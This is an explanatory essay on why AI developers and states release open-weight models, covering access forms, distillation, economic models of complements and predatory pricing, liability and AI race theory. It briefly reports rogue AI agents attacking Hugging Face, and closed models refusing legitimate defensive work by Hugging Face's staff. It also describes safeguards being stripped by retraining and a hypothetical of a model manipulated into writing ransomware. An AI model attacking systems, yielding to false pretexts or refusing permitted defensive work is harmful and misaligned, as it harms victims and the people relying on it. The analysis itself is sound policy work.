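# Why AI developers and states release or spread capable models to compete with the leaders

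## What it means for a capable model to spread, and who competes

AI companies distribute their models in two main ways. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, keep their strongest models on servers they control and charge people to use them. Others, including the Chinese start-ups DeepSeek and Moonshot AI and sometimes the American companies Meta and Amazon, have published models that anyone can download and run. Training such a model costs many millions of dollars, and the companies that give one away often compete with those that charge. Governments have an interest too. Chinese leaders promote open release, while officials in Washington have argued over whether American firms should be allowed to use the Chinese models.

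### Weights and forms of access

Developers can publish or withhold a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that a large language model is an enormous collection of these numbers, which training adjusts until the system can predict and generate text. The weights contain much of what the model has learned, so anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 2.8 trillion weights. CafeF's *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* reports that the download takes up about 1.56 terabytes and needs a server with some eight specialised Nvidia graphics cards, which limits use of the model to those who can buy or rent such a server.

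A closed model is available only through its developer's own service or a licensed host. Users type into an app, or their software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), and only the answers leave the host's servers. The developer keeps the weights and sets the price. It can also filter requests, watch for abuse, close accounts, and correct or withdraw the model. A rival can still learn a good deal from the answers.

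Staged access means giving some people access before others, or delaying the release of the weights. The developer can still change its mind until the weights are out. OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019. According to RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, the company first withheld it, citing worries about spam and offensive output, and published the weights nine months later. Anthropic declined to make its Mythos model public because it feared that attackers would use it to find and exploit software flaws. Moonshot's staging looks more commercial. On 23 October 2026 it offered K3.1 Pro through its own Kimi products and API and promised the weights by 4 November, which gave it twelve days as the only seller. RedMonk puts the usual delay for Chinese developers at 10 to 14 days and finds that American ones often take a hundred or more, if they release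 the weights at all.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. The developer loses control over who uses the model and for what. It also loses much of its power over price, because other companies can host the same weights and undercut it. But it can keep the training data and code private and go on selling its own hosted version, as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution pointed out to Scientific American. It can also attach conditions. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the K3.1 Pro licence requires a company to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if it sells the model as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year. RedMonk notes that it is not legally settled whether copyright covers weights, so it is unclear how well such terms would stand up in court. The terms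 probably restrain a large cloud company better than an anonymous user.

A fully open-source release also includes the training code and the data, or at least enough information about the data for others to study and rebuild the system. Such releases are rare. For *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition. A public consortium in Switzerland did release everything, including data and training code. Ordinary usage tends to ignore the distinction between open source and open weights. People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) acknowledges that "open source", applied to AI models, mainly refers to open weights, and the phrase usually means the same in speeches and press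 releases.

### Why a release is final

Once others have downloaded a model's published weights, its developer cannot recall or repair those copies, or see how they are used. The developer can publish a better version or take down its own download page, but the old copies will still work. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the misuse of open-weight models is a shared international concern because the risks cross borders irreversibly and the safeguards are relatively easy to remove.

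Safeguards are the training, filters, monitoring and account controls meant to stop harmful use. All but the training belong to the hosted service, so a user who downloads the weights gets only the model's trained habit of refusing, and can train that away. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research in which people disabled safeguards by retraining models on harmful examples. Developers have begun to build in some resistance. OpenAI did so for gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight models, and reported that even versions it had deliberately retrained for harm stayed below its threshold for high capability. It remains uncertain whether such methods can withstand real attackers.

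Developers therefore have to take most of their precautions before release. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training, but by the company's own figures the published model kept most of its cybersecurity skill. It solves 81% of the problems in a hard security benchmark, compared with 90.5% for an unrestricted version.

A developer can release the weights of a model it first kept closed, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, but it cannot take them back. Meta's move from its open-weight Llama models to the closed Muse Spark in 2026 did not affect the copies of Llama already in circulation.

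### Four routes to a rival

Proliferation is the spread of a capability to more actors. Open release is one way this happens, and the only one the model's owner chooses. It can also give a latecomer the quickest start. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, many Chinese laboratories built their first models on Meta's Llama and its architecture, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025).

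Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. The developer of the weaker model sends the stronger one a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Companies often do this with their own models; Google, for example, distilled its small Gemma models from Gemini. Distilling a competitor's model can breach the terms of service, and American companies and officials have accused Chinese developers of doing so. Keeping a model closed does not prevent distillation, because the copier needs only an account.

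Someone who steals a model gets the weights themselves. Anthropic warned in its IPO prospectus that state-backed hackers, insiders and applicants hired under a false identity might break into its systems and take proprietary data, including information about its models. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes this as one of many risks in the filing; Anthropic was not reporting a theft. The best-known loss of control over weights was a leak in early 2023, when Meta gave the first LLaMA model only to approved researchers and someone posted it publicly within about a week.

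Then there is independent development, in which a rival trains a comparable model with its own data and chips. Much of the necessary knowledge is public. AI scientists around the world already knew some of the methods behind DeepSeek's breakthrough when it startled investors, as Stanford HAI points out. This route limits what secrecy can achieve, because a company that withholds a model delays its rivals only until they can build an equivalent. The delay may be short: in December 2026 the best open-weight model stood where a closed one had been about three months before, by the count of Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

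A rival can combine several routes by starting from someone else's open weights, training on answers distilled from another model, and then adding its own research. This makes it hard to tell how much any one release contributed.

### The competitors and what they sell

Companies that sell access to closed models depend on those models for their income. Anthropic told investors that it earns "substantially all of our revenue" from AI. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* contrasts this with Google and Meta, which have advertising and cloud businesses. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Since late 2025, it has also promised to pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers, regardless of its sales. A company in that position would have little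 other income if models became cheap. OpenAI also depends on selling access to its best models, although it publishes the weights of some others.

Other firms earn their money elsewhere and can use a model to support their main business, since a cheap model may raise demand for their other products. Meta and Google sell advertising. Google, Amazon and Alibaba rent out cloud computing, and Nvidia sells chips. Nvidia has committed more than $100 billion over five years to its own computing capacity, and Mint's *Nvidia launches Nemotron 4 as Jensen Huang returns as CEO* reports that the company expects a growing share of this to support training open models.

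Amazon came late to open release. At a conference in 2025, Matt Garman, who runs its cloud division, said of open-weight models, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." At the same conference a year later, Amazon gave away the weights of Ergo, a model with 1.1 trillion parameters. Amazon (2026) explained that customers wanted the control that open weights bring. *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (Anews, 2026) reports that the company also sells Ergo as a hosted service running on its own chips. Amazon and Google each have a stake in both open and closed models, since both also own shares in Anthropic, supply it with computing and resell its models.

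The followers, start-ups whose best models are clearly behind the leaders', include DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai in China, Mistral in France and Thinking Machines in the United States. They sell subscriptions and API access much as Anthropic does, but with less money and computing power. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because demand exceeded its server capacity. Publishing the weights let other companies run the model in their data centres for customers Moonshot could not serve. Chan called this "an amplifying effect", and he thinks that American restrictions on chip exports to China make the strategy more attractive there. But RedMonk considers the finances of open-weight start-ups even more uncertain than those of the closed companies.

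Governments care who depends on whose models. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" in AI, and a Chinese state investment fund of about $8 billion helps subsidise developers. Stanford HAI judges that Chinese government support has played a substantial part in the growth of open-weight models but is not the only cause, and that this support is not guaranteed to last. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. In late July 2026, the Treasury secretary and the White House science adviser floated a ban on American companies' use of Chinese models, but according to Mozilla, Washington then declined to pursue it.

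### Main releases, 2023 to 2026

- March 2023: The weights of Meta's LLaMA leak onto the public internet.
- July 2024: Meta publishes Llama 3.1, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters.
- December 2024: DeepSeek, then little known outside China, releases the weights of its V3 model.
- January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1, which reasons through a problem in steps before answering, and Nvidia suffers the largest one-day loss of any company in American stock-market history.
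- August 2025: OpenAI releases gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.
- Spring 2026: Meta launches Muse Spark as a closed model.
- 27 July 2026: Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3, which Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) calls the largest open-weight model to date.
- August 2026: Alibaba says that it will publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, the first time it has done so for its top "Max" line.
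- 4 November 2026: Moonshot publishes the weights of K3.1 Pro, in the same week as Mistral releases those of Large 4.
- November 2026: Alibaba offers a preview of its next model, Qwen4-Max, by subscription only and announces no plan to open it, as OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지* reports.
- 1 December 2026: Amazon publishes the weights of Ergo.

### Induced harm, and what the evidence has to answer

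The models in this list can write working software and carry out long tasks, and some people will want to use them to hurt others. Induced harm is harm that a model causes or helps cause because a person got it to. Suppose a man who wants to extort money from a hospital asks a model for a program that will lock the hospital's patient records. The model refuses, but writes the program after he claims to be running an authorised security test. On a hosted service, the developer might notice the exchange and close his account. If he runs an open-weight model on his own machine, nobody monitors what he does, and he can retrain the model until it stops refusing.

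Harm that a model starts unprompted is a separate problem. In July 2026, rogue OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, the platform where developers share models. The incident also showed that safeguards can hinder defenders. Closed models refused to help Hugging Face's staff with the defence, so they used GLM, an open-weight model from Z.ai, instead.

Releasing a model can both benefit and harm people its developer never had in mind. With Llama, Meta stood to gain if outsiders improved a model that it did not need to sell. The release also gave Chinese laboratories a head start, which was probably not the aim. The evidence for what Meta's executives did intend is their statements and conduct. Each release therefore raises three questions that must be answered separately: what the actor gains by spreading the model, what it intends, and what the spread has in fact done.

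## Economic theory of when a firm gains by giving its model away

A firm that gives away a model loses fees it could have charged for access, so it gains only if the release brings in something worth more. The programmer Joel Spolsky described one way this can happen in *Strategy Letter V* (2002), a post on his blog Joel on Software. He argued that most companies that spent heavily on free software did so because it helped them sell something else.

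### Cheap complements

Two products are complements if people usually buy them together. When one gets cheaper, demand for the other rises, so cheaper flights to Miami help fill the city's hotels. A hotel owner would like the airlines to compete until they can charge little more than their costs. Spolsky wrote that "smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements", that is, to make them so cheap and interchangeable that nobody can charge a premium for them.

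His examples come from the computer industry. IBM published the technical details of its personal computer so that other manufacturers could make memory cards, hard drives and printers for it, and the cheap add-ons helped to sell PCs. But Microsoft had kept the right to license the PC's operating system to other companies. Rivals used IBM's documentation to clone the machine, the PC itself became a commodity, and IBM could not stop the higher sales from enriching Microsoft.

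Spolsky argues that Sun Microsystems made a mistake by promoting Java. Sun sold computers, and Java made them easier to replace by letting the same program run on any manufacturer's machine. Giving a product away works as a strategy only for a firm that keeps something scarce to sell.

AI models have several complements, the most direct being cloud computing, because a business that uses a model needs computers to run it on. Suppose the business pays $10 for a job, of which $6 goes to the model's developer and $4 to the cloud company. A free model cuts the bill to $4, so the business will probably run more jobs and buy more computing. A cloud company that releases a model will not capture all the new demand, since anyone with servers may host the weights. If it has a fifth of the cloud market, it might expect about a fifth of the extra business, unless customers prefer to rent a model from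 the firm that made it.

A chip maker can gain no matter which cloud company wins a customer, as long as that company buys its chips. Closed developers such as Anthropic spend a great deal of their income on computing, so the newsletter A Letter a Day overstates their conflict with chip makers when it argues that every dollar they earn from their models is a dollar that doesn't go toward demand for chips. Nvidia's better reason to fund open models may be that it wants many customers, since two or three very large ones could bargain down its prices or design their own chips.

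Releasing a model makes money less directly for an advertising company. Meta does not need customers to pay for a model if the model helps it choose what people see, or helps advertisers write and target their messages. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) contrasts OpenAI, for which having the best model is the business goal, with Meta, which may treat advanced AI as a tool for other goals. If outsiders improve a published model, Meta can adopt their improvements. Developers who get used to its model may also build software that fits easily with Meta's systems. These benefits are hard to price, and Meta could get some of them by using a model that another company had released.

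A firm can also have a defensive motive for giving its model away. *Laws of Tech*, an essay that builds on Spolsky's, describes companies that dominate one layer of an industry and encourage so much competition in a neighbouring layer that no rival monopolist can arise there. An advertising company that depends on a single AI supplier might one day face much higher prices, so it has reason to pay for an alternative even if the alternative earns nothing.

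### A test with three numbers

A simple test brings these considerations together. It is an illustration and comes from no published study. A release pays if

**C + D > R**

C is what the firm gains through its complements, D is the value to the firm of the leader's loss, and R is the access revenue the firm gives up. The firm measures each relative to keeping the model closed and converts future amounts to present value.

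R is smaller than the firm's total revenue from access, because the firm can keep selling its own hosted version after a release. The test leaves out the cost of training, because the company has already spent that money whether or not it publishes the weights. When Matt Garman of Amazon said in 2025 that he would not give away something he had spent billions to build, he was treating a past cost as a reason to charge. The cost does matter earlier, when the company decides whether to train the model. The test also leaves out what the releaser might lose if people use the model to do harm.

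A company near the frontier with C = 60, D = 30 and R = 100 would gain C + D = 90 by releasing its model and lose R = 100, so it keeps the model closed. A company further behind, with the same C and D but an R of only 40, would gain a net 50 by releasing.

R falls quickly as a model falls further behind the frontier, because buyers have more alternatives. An article from the business school MIT Sloan says that high markups on closed models are all but inevitable while so few companies compete. A developer whose model resembles five others cannot charge such markups. The pattern of releases seems to fit this theory. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) finds that companies are less likely to open a model the further it outperforms its rivals, and that large technology companies are more likely to open theirs.

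The company with an R of 40 would release its model even if D were zero, because C alone is greater than R. With C at 60 and D at 30, the leader's loss changes the decision only for a company whose R is between 60 and 90. If R is 75, the company releases the model when it values the leader's loss at 30 and keeps it closed when it values that loss at 10. So when a firm that sells a lot of computing releases a model, the release is weak evidence of whether the firm wanted to hurt anyone.

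### Why the leader's loss may be worth little

D is probably the most doubtful of the three quantities. If customers stop paying OpenAI $1 billion and use a free model instead, the customers keep most of that money. A follower benefits only indirectly, because OpenAI has less to spend on its next model or less power to raise its prices later.

Every other follower also benefits, whether or not it contributed. If two followers each have C = 60, D = 30 and R = 75, either one can gain 15 by releasing a model when the other would not. But if one releases, the other collects the 30 from the leader's loss and gives up nothing, so each would rather wait for the other. A follower that is sure somebody else will release gets D in any case, so it has reason to release only if its own C is greater than its own R. Waiting becomes more tempting as the number of followers grows.

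A follower that waits also loses customers to a rival's free model. Suppose this cuts its access revenue from 75 to 50. It now gives up only 50 by releasing its own weights, against a C of 60, so it may as well release them. One release could therefore lead to others. It could also make further releases pointless, because the complement is already cheap and a second free model adds less to C than the first did.

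A release also strengthens the other followers that the releaser competes with. They can study the model, build on it and host it, as Chinese laboratories did with Llama. A free model of middling strength is also a closer substitute for other middling models than for the best one, so the other followers may have to cut their prices before the leader does. Bloomberg Law's *Open-Source AI Models Boost Competition, DOJ Antitrust Head Says* (2025) reports that Gail Slater, then the head of antitrust at the US Justice Department, welcomed the ability to build on open models because, in her view, it removes a significant barrier for start-ups. A follower that hopes to become the next leader has less reason to welcome this, because those start-ups will compete with it too.

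The leader may not lose much even when a rival gives its model away. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that companies sell a service, and the weights are only one part of it. Customers also pay for the software around the model, for computing capacity, and for a supplier who takes contractual responsibility. Many continue to pay several times the price of an open model. Spolsky had seen the same thing with office software, where a free rival to Microsoft Office still took people time and trouble to learn.

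Wu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deployment Dilemma and Innovation Paradox*, worked out how a leader might respond. In their model a closed developer first decides how good to make its technology and what to charge. A deployer, meaning a business that builds a product on somebody else's model, then either pays for the closed model or runs an open one on its own hardware. Wu and colleagues considered two kinds of open developer:

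- One always reaches a fixed fraction of the leader's performance. The deployer then always chooses the closed model, even in examples where the open one is 40% better. The leader cuts its price, and it can also hold back its own model, which holds back the open one with it.
- The other sets its performance independently. The leader cannot hold this developer back, so it improves its own model and lowers its price. If the open model is good enough, the leader can no longer win the customer at a profit and leaves the market. This happened at the two highest of the eight performance levels in their numerical example.

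A leader can thus keep its customers and still lose income, because it has to cut prices to keep them. Market share alone would understate D. But Wu and colleagues assume that the deployer must buy and run its own hardware, which makes the open option expensive. In practice, a deployer can rent an open model from a cloud company, so they probably overstate how safe the leader's position is.

### Formal models of the decision to open

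*Open (?) AI* (Leisten, 2025) formalises the complements argument, and *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) summarises Leisten's version. A founder owns a foundation model (a general model that others adapt to many uses), and developers build applications on it. The founder can keep the model closed and sell access to the model and its applications, or give the model away and earn money from a complementary service such as hosting or partnerships with large companies. Leisten finds that opening the model can be more profitable if the service earns enough and if outside applications add enough to demand for that service.

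This result depends on the founder getting a good share of the complementary business. If ten other companies host the same model at cost, demand for hosting may rise sharply while the founder earns very little from it. Jamison and Yu also estimate that the immediate benefits of openness are less than half its immediate costs, which suggests that developers are counting on later gains.

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies how open a company should be when it expects a new rival. Its economic model has two periods and three firms. An incumbent sells access to its AI model, a deployer adapts that model for an application, and an entrant offers a competing model in the second period.

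The incumbent moves first, setting a high or low fee and deciding how open to be. Openness covers the weights, documentation, tools and usage rights it publishes to make its model easier to adapt. The deployer then decides how much work to put into its application, and more work attracts more use. In the second period, the deployer chooses between the two suppliers and adapts that supplier's model. The deployer earns money on each use, less the supplier's fee and the cost of adaptation. The incumbent earns its fee on each use, but gets nothing in the second period if the deployer chooses the other supplier.

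What happens in the first period changes the deployer's costs in the second. If the incumbent was open, the deployer can reuse the published tools and configurations with the entrant's model, so switching is cheaper. If the deployer has used the incumbent's model heavily, it has learned how to get good results from it, so staying is cheaper. Both suppliers charge the low fee and are fully open in the second period, and the deployer stays with the incumbent if

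**k × Q ≥ openness in the first period**

Q is the deployer's work in the first period, which in this model equals the amount of use, and k is how strongly experience reduces later costs. A lower fee and greater openness both encourage more work, which helps to keep the deployer, but greater openness also makes the entrant more attractive.

Xu and colleagues find that the incumbent will choose one of three strategies, which they call Harvest, Defend and Dominate. The table applies their formulas to one of their examples, in which the deployer earns 5 per use, the fee is either 2.5 or 0.5, and openness can be at most 1.5.

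| Strategy | Strength of learning (k) | First-period fee | First-period openness | Second-period supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | up to 0.19 | 2.5 | 1.5 | Entrant |
| Defend | 0.19 to 0.24 | 2.5 | 0.32, rising to 0.42 | Incumbent |
| Dominate | 0.24 to 0.27 | 0.5 | 1.14, rising towards 1.5 | Incumbent |

When learning is weak, the incumbent would have to give up too much to keep the deployer. At k = 0.1, it earns 7.8 from Harvest and 6.8 from Defend, so it opens its model fully, which encourages use, and charges the high fee until the deployer leaves. At k = 0.22, Defend earns 8.2 and Harvest still earns 7.8, so the incumbent publishes much less and keeps the deployer. When learning is stronger still, the incumbent does best by charging the low fee. The deployer then gains so much experience that it stays even though the incumbent publishes most of what would help it leave.

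Openness thus falls and then rises as learning becomes more important. An incumbent may therefore open its model because it expects to lose the customer anyway, rather than to harm a rival. In this game, the entrant is always fully open, but that is an artifact of the game ending after the second period, which means its openness cannot help anyone who comes later.

The pattern depends on the assumption that experience with one model doesn't help with another. When Xu and colleagues let some of it carry over, the incumbent has a harder time keeping the deployer, and Dominate can disappear. They also assume that the two models are about equally capable, which removes the follower's main handicap, and that the incumbent can set the price of its hosted service however open its model is. Their reference case is Alibaba, which publishes the weights of its Qwen models and charges for running them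 on its own cloud. But other companies can host Qwen too, and competition among hosts would push down the high fee that makes Harvest attractive.

A law requiring full openness would also change the fee. An incumbent that would have chosen Dominate could no longer keep its customer, so it would have no reason to offer a low fee and would switch to Harvest. With the values above and k = 0.26, the deployer's work falls from 5.4 to 3.1 in the first period and rises only from 13.6 to 14.1 in the second. Total welfare (the profits of all three firms plus the benefit to users) falls by about 3%. Where learning is weaker, the law leaves welfare unchanged or raises it.

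Most real laws reward openness instead of requiring it. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts open-source models from some documentation duties. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) examines how the legal definition of "open" affects a developer's choice. The players are a regulator, a generalist who makes a model and a specialist who adapts it. The regulator announces how open a model must be, on a scale from 0 to 1, to count as open source, and the penalty for a developer whose model falls short. The penalty represents the legal duties that open models avoid. The generalist and the specialist bargain over how to divide their revenue, the generalist decides how open to make the model, and the specialist decides how much to improve it.

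A generalist that keeps its model closed earns a bargained share of the revenue but has to pay to run the model. As it opens the model, it loses that share and gains only in reputation. It also has to document and release the model, while users take over the running costs. An open model is cheaper for the specialist to improve, but the specialist has to pay to run it. Without regulation, developers of strong models in this framework tend to keep them closed, while developers of weaker models may partly open them so that specialists will make them worth using.

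Qiu and colleagues then derive the penalty at which a developer will change its mind. It opens the model just enough to meet the definition if

**p > t × [a₀ + (s − e − c) × a₁]**

where p is the penalty and t is the required openness. The model's performance is a₀ before the specialist's work and a₁ after it. The generalist's share of the revenue is s, its gain in reputation is e, and c is the cost of running the model, the last three per unit of performance. Suppose performance is 1 before and after, s is 0.5, e is 0.15 and c is 0.01. If the definition requires an openness of 0.5, the penalty has to exceed 0.67. For a model five times as strong it has to exceed 3.35. A penalty of 1 would therefore open the weaker model and leave the stronger one closed.

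A badly chosen rule can make things worse. If its definition of openness is too demanding for the size of the penalty, the developer pays the penalty and keeps its model closed, so both firms lose and nobody gains access. If the definition and the penalty are both too high, the developer withdraws the model. For weak models, Qiu and colleagues find a range of rules that leave both firms better off, because the specialist makes large improvements that the two can share. For strong models, a rule can at best move income from the developer to the specialist.

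In the simple test, a legal exemption adds to the gains from release. The company with C = 60, D = 30 and R = 100 would publish its model if the exemption were worth 15. But Qiu and colleagues note that the EU withholds the exemption from open-source products that their makers monetise. A company that releases a model to sell a service around it might not qualify, which would limit the law's effect on the firms with a large C.

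Qiu and colleagues assume a single developer with no competitors, whose only reward for openness is reputation. Their framework omits sales of chips or computing, and any leader the developer might want to weaken. It can show how a legal definition shifts a decision at the margin, but not whether a follower gains by undercutting OpenAI or Anthropic. Qiu and colleagues leave competition among several developers to future work.

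### Comparison with predatory pricing

A free product that cost millions to make can look like predatory pricing, in which a firm sells below cost to drive out a rival and then raises its prices. The firm profits only if it later earns back more than it lost, which economists call recoupment. The longer it has to wait for the money, the more it needs to earn. To recoup its losses, the rival has to leave or shrink, the firm has to be able to raise its price, and something has to keep new competitors out while the price is high.

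Open weights make the last two conditions hard to meet. The releaser cannot take back the copies, and any company with suitable servers can host them. If the releaser tried to charge far more than it costs to run the model, customers would move to another host. Even if the leader went bankrupt, that would not help the releaser much, because it would still have to compete with the free copies.

The releaser could try to earn the money back by keeping its next model closed, but the free model limits what it can charge. If a customer values the free model at 70 and the new one at 100, the firm can charge at most 30 more for the new one than the customer would spend running the old one. This limit weakens as the free model becomes outdated, so recovering the money may be possible in a field that moves so fast. Meta's change from open Llama models to the closed Muse Spark would fit such a plan,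 but it would fit equally well if Meta had given up on an expensive strategy.

A firm might also recover the money through a complement. Microsoft gave away its web browser in the 1990s, and Spolsky thought that Netscape, which made a rival browser, had reason to worry that Microsoft, once it was the only supplier of browsers, could charge for browsing in some other way, such as by raising the price of Windows. That would have worked because Microsoft controlled both the browser and Windows. A cloud company that releases a model doesn't control the copies, and it doesn't control the price of computing because it competes with other cloud companies. A chip maker with few rivals might do better. A restrictive licence such as Moonshot's can also give the releaser back some control.

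A firm that gains enough from its complements does not need to recoup losses later, because it can profit from the release straight away, even if the leader stays in business and prices stay low. A firm whose backer does not insist on profit does not need to recoup its losses either. Chinese laboratories can draw on state-guided investment funds, public computing infrastructure and vouchers that reduce the cost of computing, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. Such support could let a company afford a release that would never earn its money back in the market, whether or not anyone intended to drive out a competitor.

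## Theory of races in which models can cause harm

The simple test of whether a release pays, C + D against R, ignores anyone who gets hurt. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, suggests how to bring them in: a private developer weighs its profit against the share of the harm that it bears itself, for instance through lawsuits or lost customers. A release then pays if

**C + D − R > b × H**

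H is the expected harm that the release adds, in present value, and b is the share of it that the developer bears.

The company with C = 60, D = 30 and R = 40 gained 50 by releasing its model. If the release adds expected harm of 500, the company still gains as long as it bears less than 10% of that harm. At 5%, it bears 25 of the harm and still gains 25 overall, while other people bear the remaining 475. The company tolerates more harm because it benefits from the leader's loss. Without that benefit (D = 0), it would gain only 20 from the release and would hold back once its share of the harm reached 4%.

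H covers only the marginal risk, the harm people could not have done with existing models and tools. If they could have done 450 of the 500 anyway, H is 50 and the developer gains from the release at any share below 100%. Every release therefore lowers H for the next developer with a model of similar strength. A series of followers could each add very little harm but together put a dangerous capability into circulation.

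Making developers pay for all the harm could lead them to withhold models that do more good than harm. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a firm without competitors deploys a risky AI system at the best time for society if its share of the harm equals its share of the benefits. Suppose a free model is worth 50 to its developer and 950 to its users. The developer gets 5% of the benefit, so it should bear 5% of the harm. If the model caused 500 of harm and the developer had to bear all of it, the developer would withhold the model even though the total benefit is twice the harm. The calculation is more complicated when part of the developer's gain is a competitor's loss, because society as a whole gets nothing from that part.

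### How induced harm can benefit a rival

The simplest possibility is that the releaser avoids paying for most of the harm its model causes. Victims may never learn which model a criminal used, and even if they do, the criminal may have retrained it first. Victims may also live in another country. A start-up with assets of 100 cannot pay damages of 500, whatever a court decides. Commey warns that open release can be excessive when it commoditises a competitor's product and the harm from misuse falls on third parties. This route requires only weak liability, so it is probably the best founded of the four by which harm could affect a rival's incentives. However, the releaser does not gain from the harm, and would do just as well or slightly better if nobody misused the model.

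A rival can also pick up users whom a careful leader refuses. A security company that gets a refusal on one job in fifty may find it simpler to take all fifty elsewhere. In July 2026, commercial models refused to help Hugging Face's staff because their records of the attack, more than 17,000 events, contained real attack commands. The staff ran Z.ai's GLM on their own machines instead, which also kept the evidence away from outside companies. Commey points out that nobody has measured how often such refusals happen or how long it takes to get an exception. Z.ai presumably earned nothing directly from Hugging Face's use of GLM, although the publicity may have been worth something. A lax company that hosts its own model would collect fees, probably mostly from legitimate users, who are more numerous than criminals and have budgets for software.

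An incident involving the leader's model might bring the leader lawsuits and distrust and send its customers to competitors, but it might also frighten people away from AI in general. Suppose a market is worth 1,000, of which the leader has 500 and a follower has 100. After an incident, a tenth of the leader's business moves to its competitors in proportion to their size, so the follower gains 10. If the incident also reduces everybody's sales by 10%, the follower ends up with 99, slightly less than before.

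Choi and colleagues give a reason to expect such a spillover. They assume that the risks of competing AI systems are correlated because developers build them by similar methods, so a failure in one is evidence about the others. The correlation should be especially strong for a follower that distilled the leader's model. New rules might also hurt the follower more than the leader, because a developer can add monitoring to a hosted service but not to a published model. A follower could in principle try to provoke an incident with the leader's model, but it would risk its own market and, if discovered, liability.

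A state may instead compete because it fears that others will use a foreign company's model against it, for instance to find flaws in its networks. The company can monitor or withdraw the model, but it answers to another government. The state may therefore want an equivalent model of its own, which it could get by supporting domestic developers, or it may want to slow the leader down. An equivalent helps only if the state's defenders use it. If the state gets it by encouraging an open release, its enemies and its own criminals get it too. The theory cannot settle whether a given government reasons this way.

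### What restrains a releaser

A released model can cause harm in the releaser's own country. Commey notes that China requires companies offering AI services to the public to handle incidents and, in some cases, pass security assessments. These rules do not let the government recall copies held abroad, and they do not cover research or internal use at home. A state that encourages open release to weaken a foreign company also lets anyone in its own territory run the same model. This matters more to a government than to a company, because the government has to deal with every victim in the country.

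Mistakes do more harm when a release can't be reversed. Suppose a model has a one in ten chance of being able to do damage worth 5,000. A company that hosts the model and shuts it down after the first tenth of the damage faces an expected harm of 50. A company that has published the weights faces 500. Choi and colleagues assume that firms can withdraw a system if it proves unsafe, so early deployment in their framework is partly a useful experiment. A company that publishes weights runs the same experiment but can't stop it. Irreversibility discourages release only to the extent that the releaser bears the extra harm, and if b is close to zero, that harm falls on others.

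Rivals can retaliate against a follower that releases a model openly. A leader can cut its own prices, or publish a strong model of its own and eliminate the follower's remaining revenue from selling access. A foreign government can ban the follower's model or restrict the chips it needs. An open release is easy to retaliate against because the developer usually puts its name on it. Retaliation is a weaker threat against a company that sells little abroad or already faces restrictions on chips.

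### Cutting safety to win

Race theory examines how competition affects the care that developers take. The standard starting point is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project then succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise ends in disaster.

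A team gets 1 if its own project succeeds, 1 minus its enmity if another team's succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team picks the safety level that is best for it given what the others do. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to a case where the maximum capability is 2.

| What teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
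|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

*Probability of disaster*

Enmity between teams increases the danger. Knowledge of rivals' capabilities does too, because a team that sees a close rival will cut its safety to stay ahead. Adding teams usually increases the danger, but it can reduce it when teams know only their own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. At an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

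Open release could change several of these inputs. It brings in more teams and lets everyone measure how good the releaser's model is. Teams that build on the same published weights will also be closer in capability. For two teams that know each other's capability and have an enmity of 1, halving the maximum capability to 1 raises the risk from 42% to 67%. But Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing technology to build trust, which would lower enmity and so reduce the risk. Which effect is larger depends on whether the leaders see a release as a contribution or an attack.

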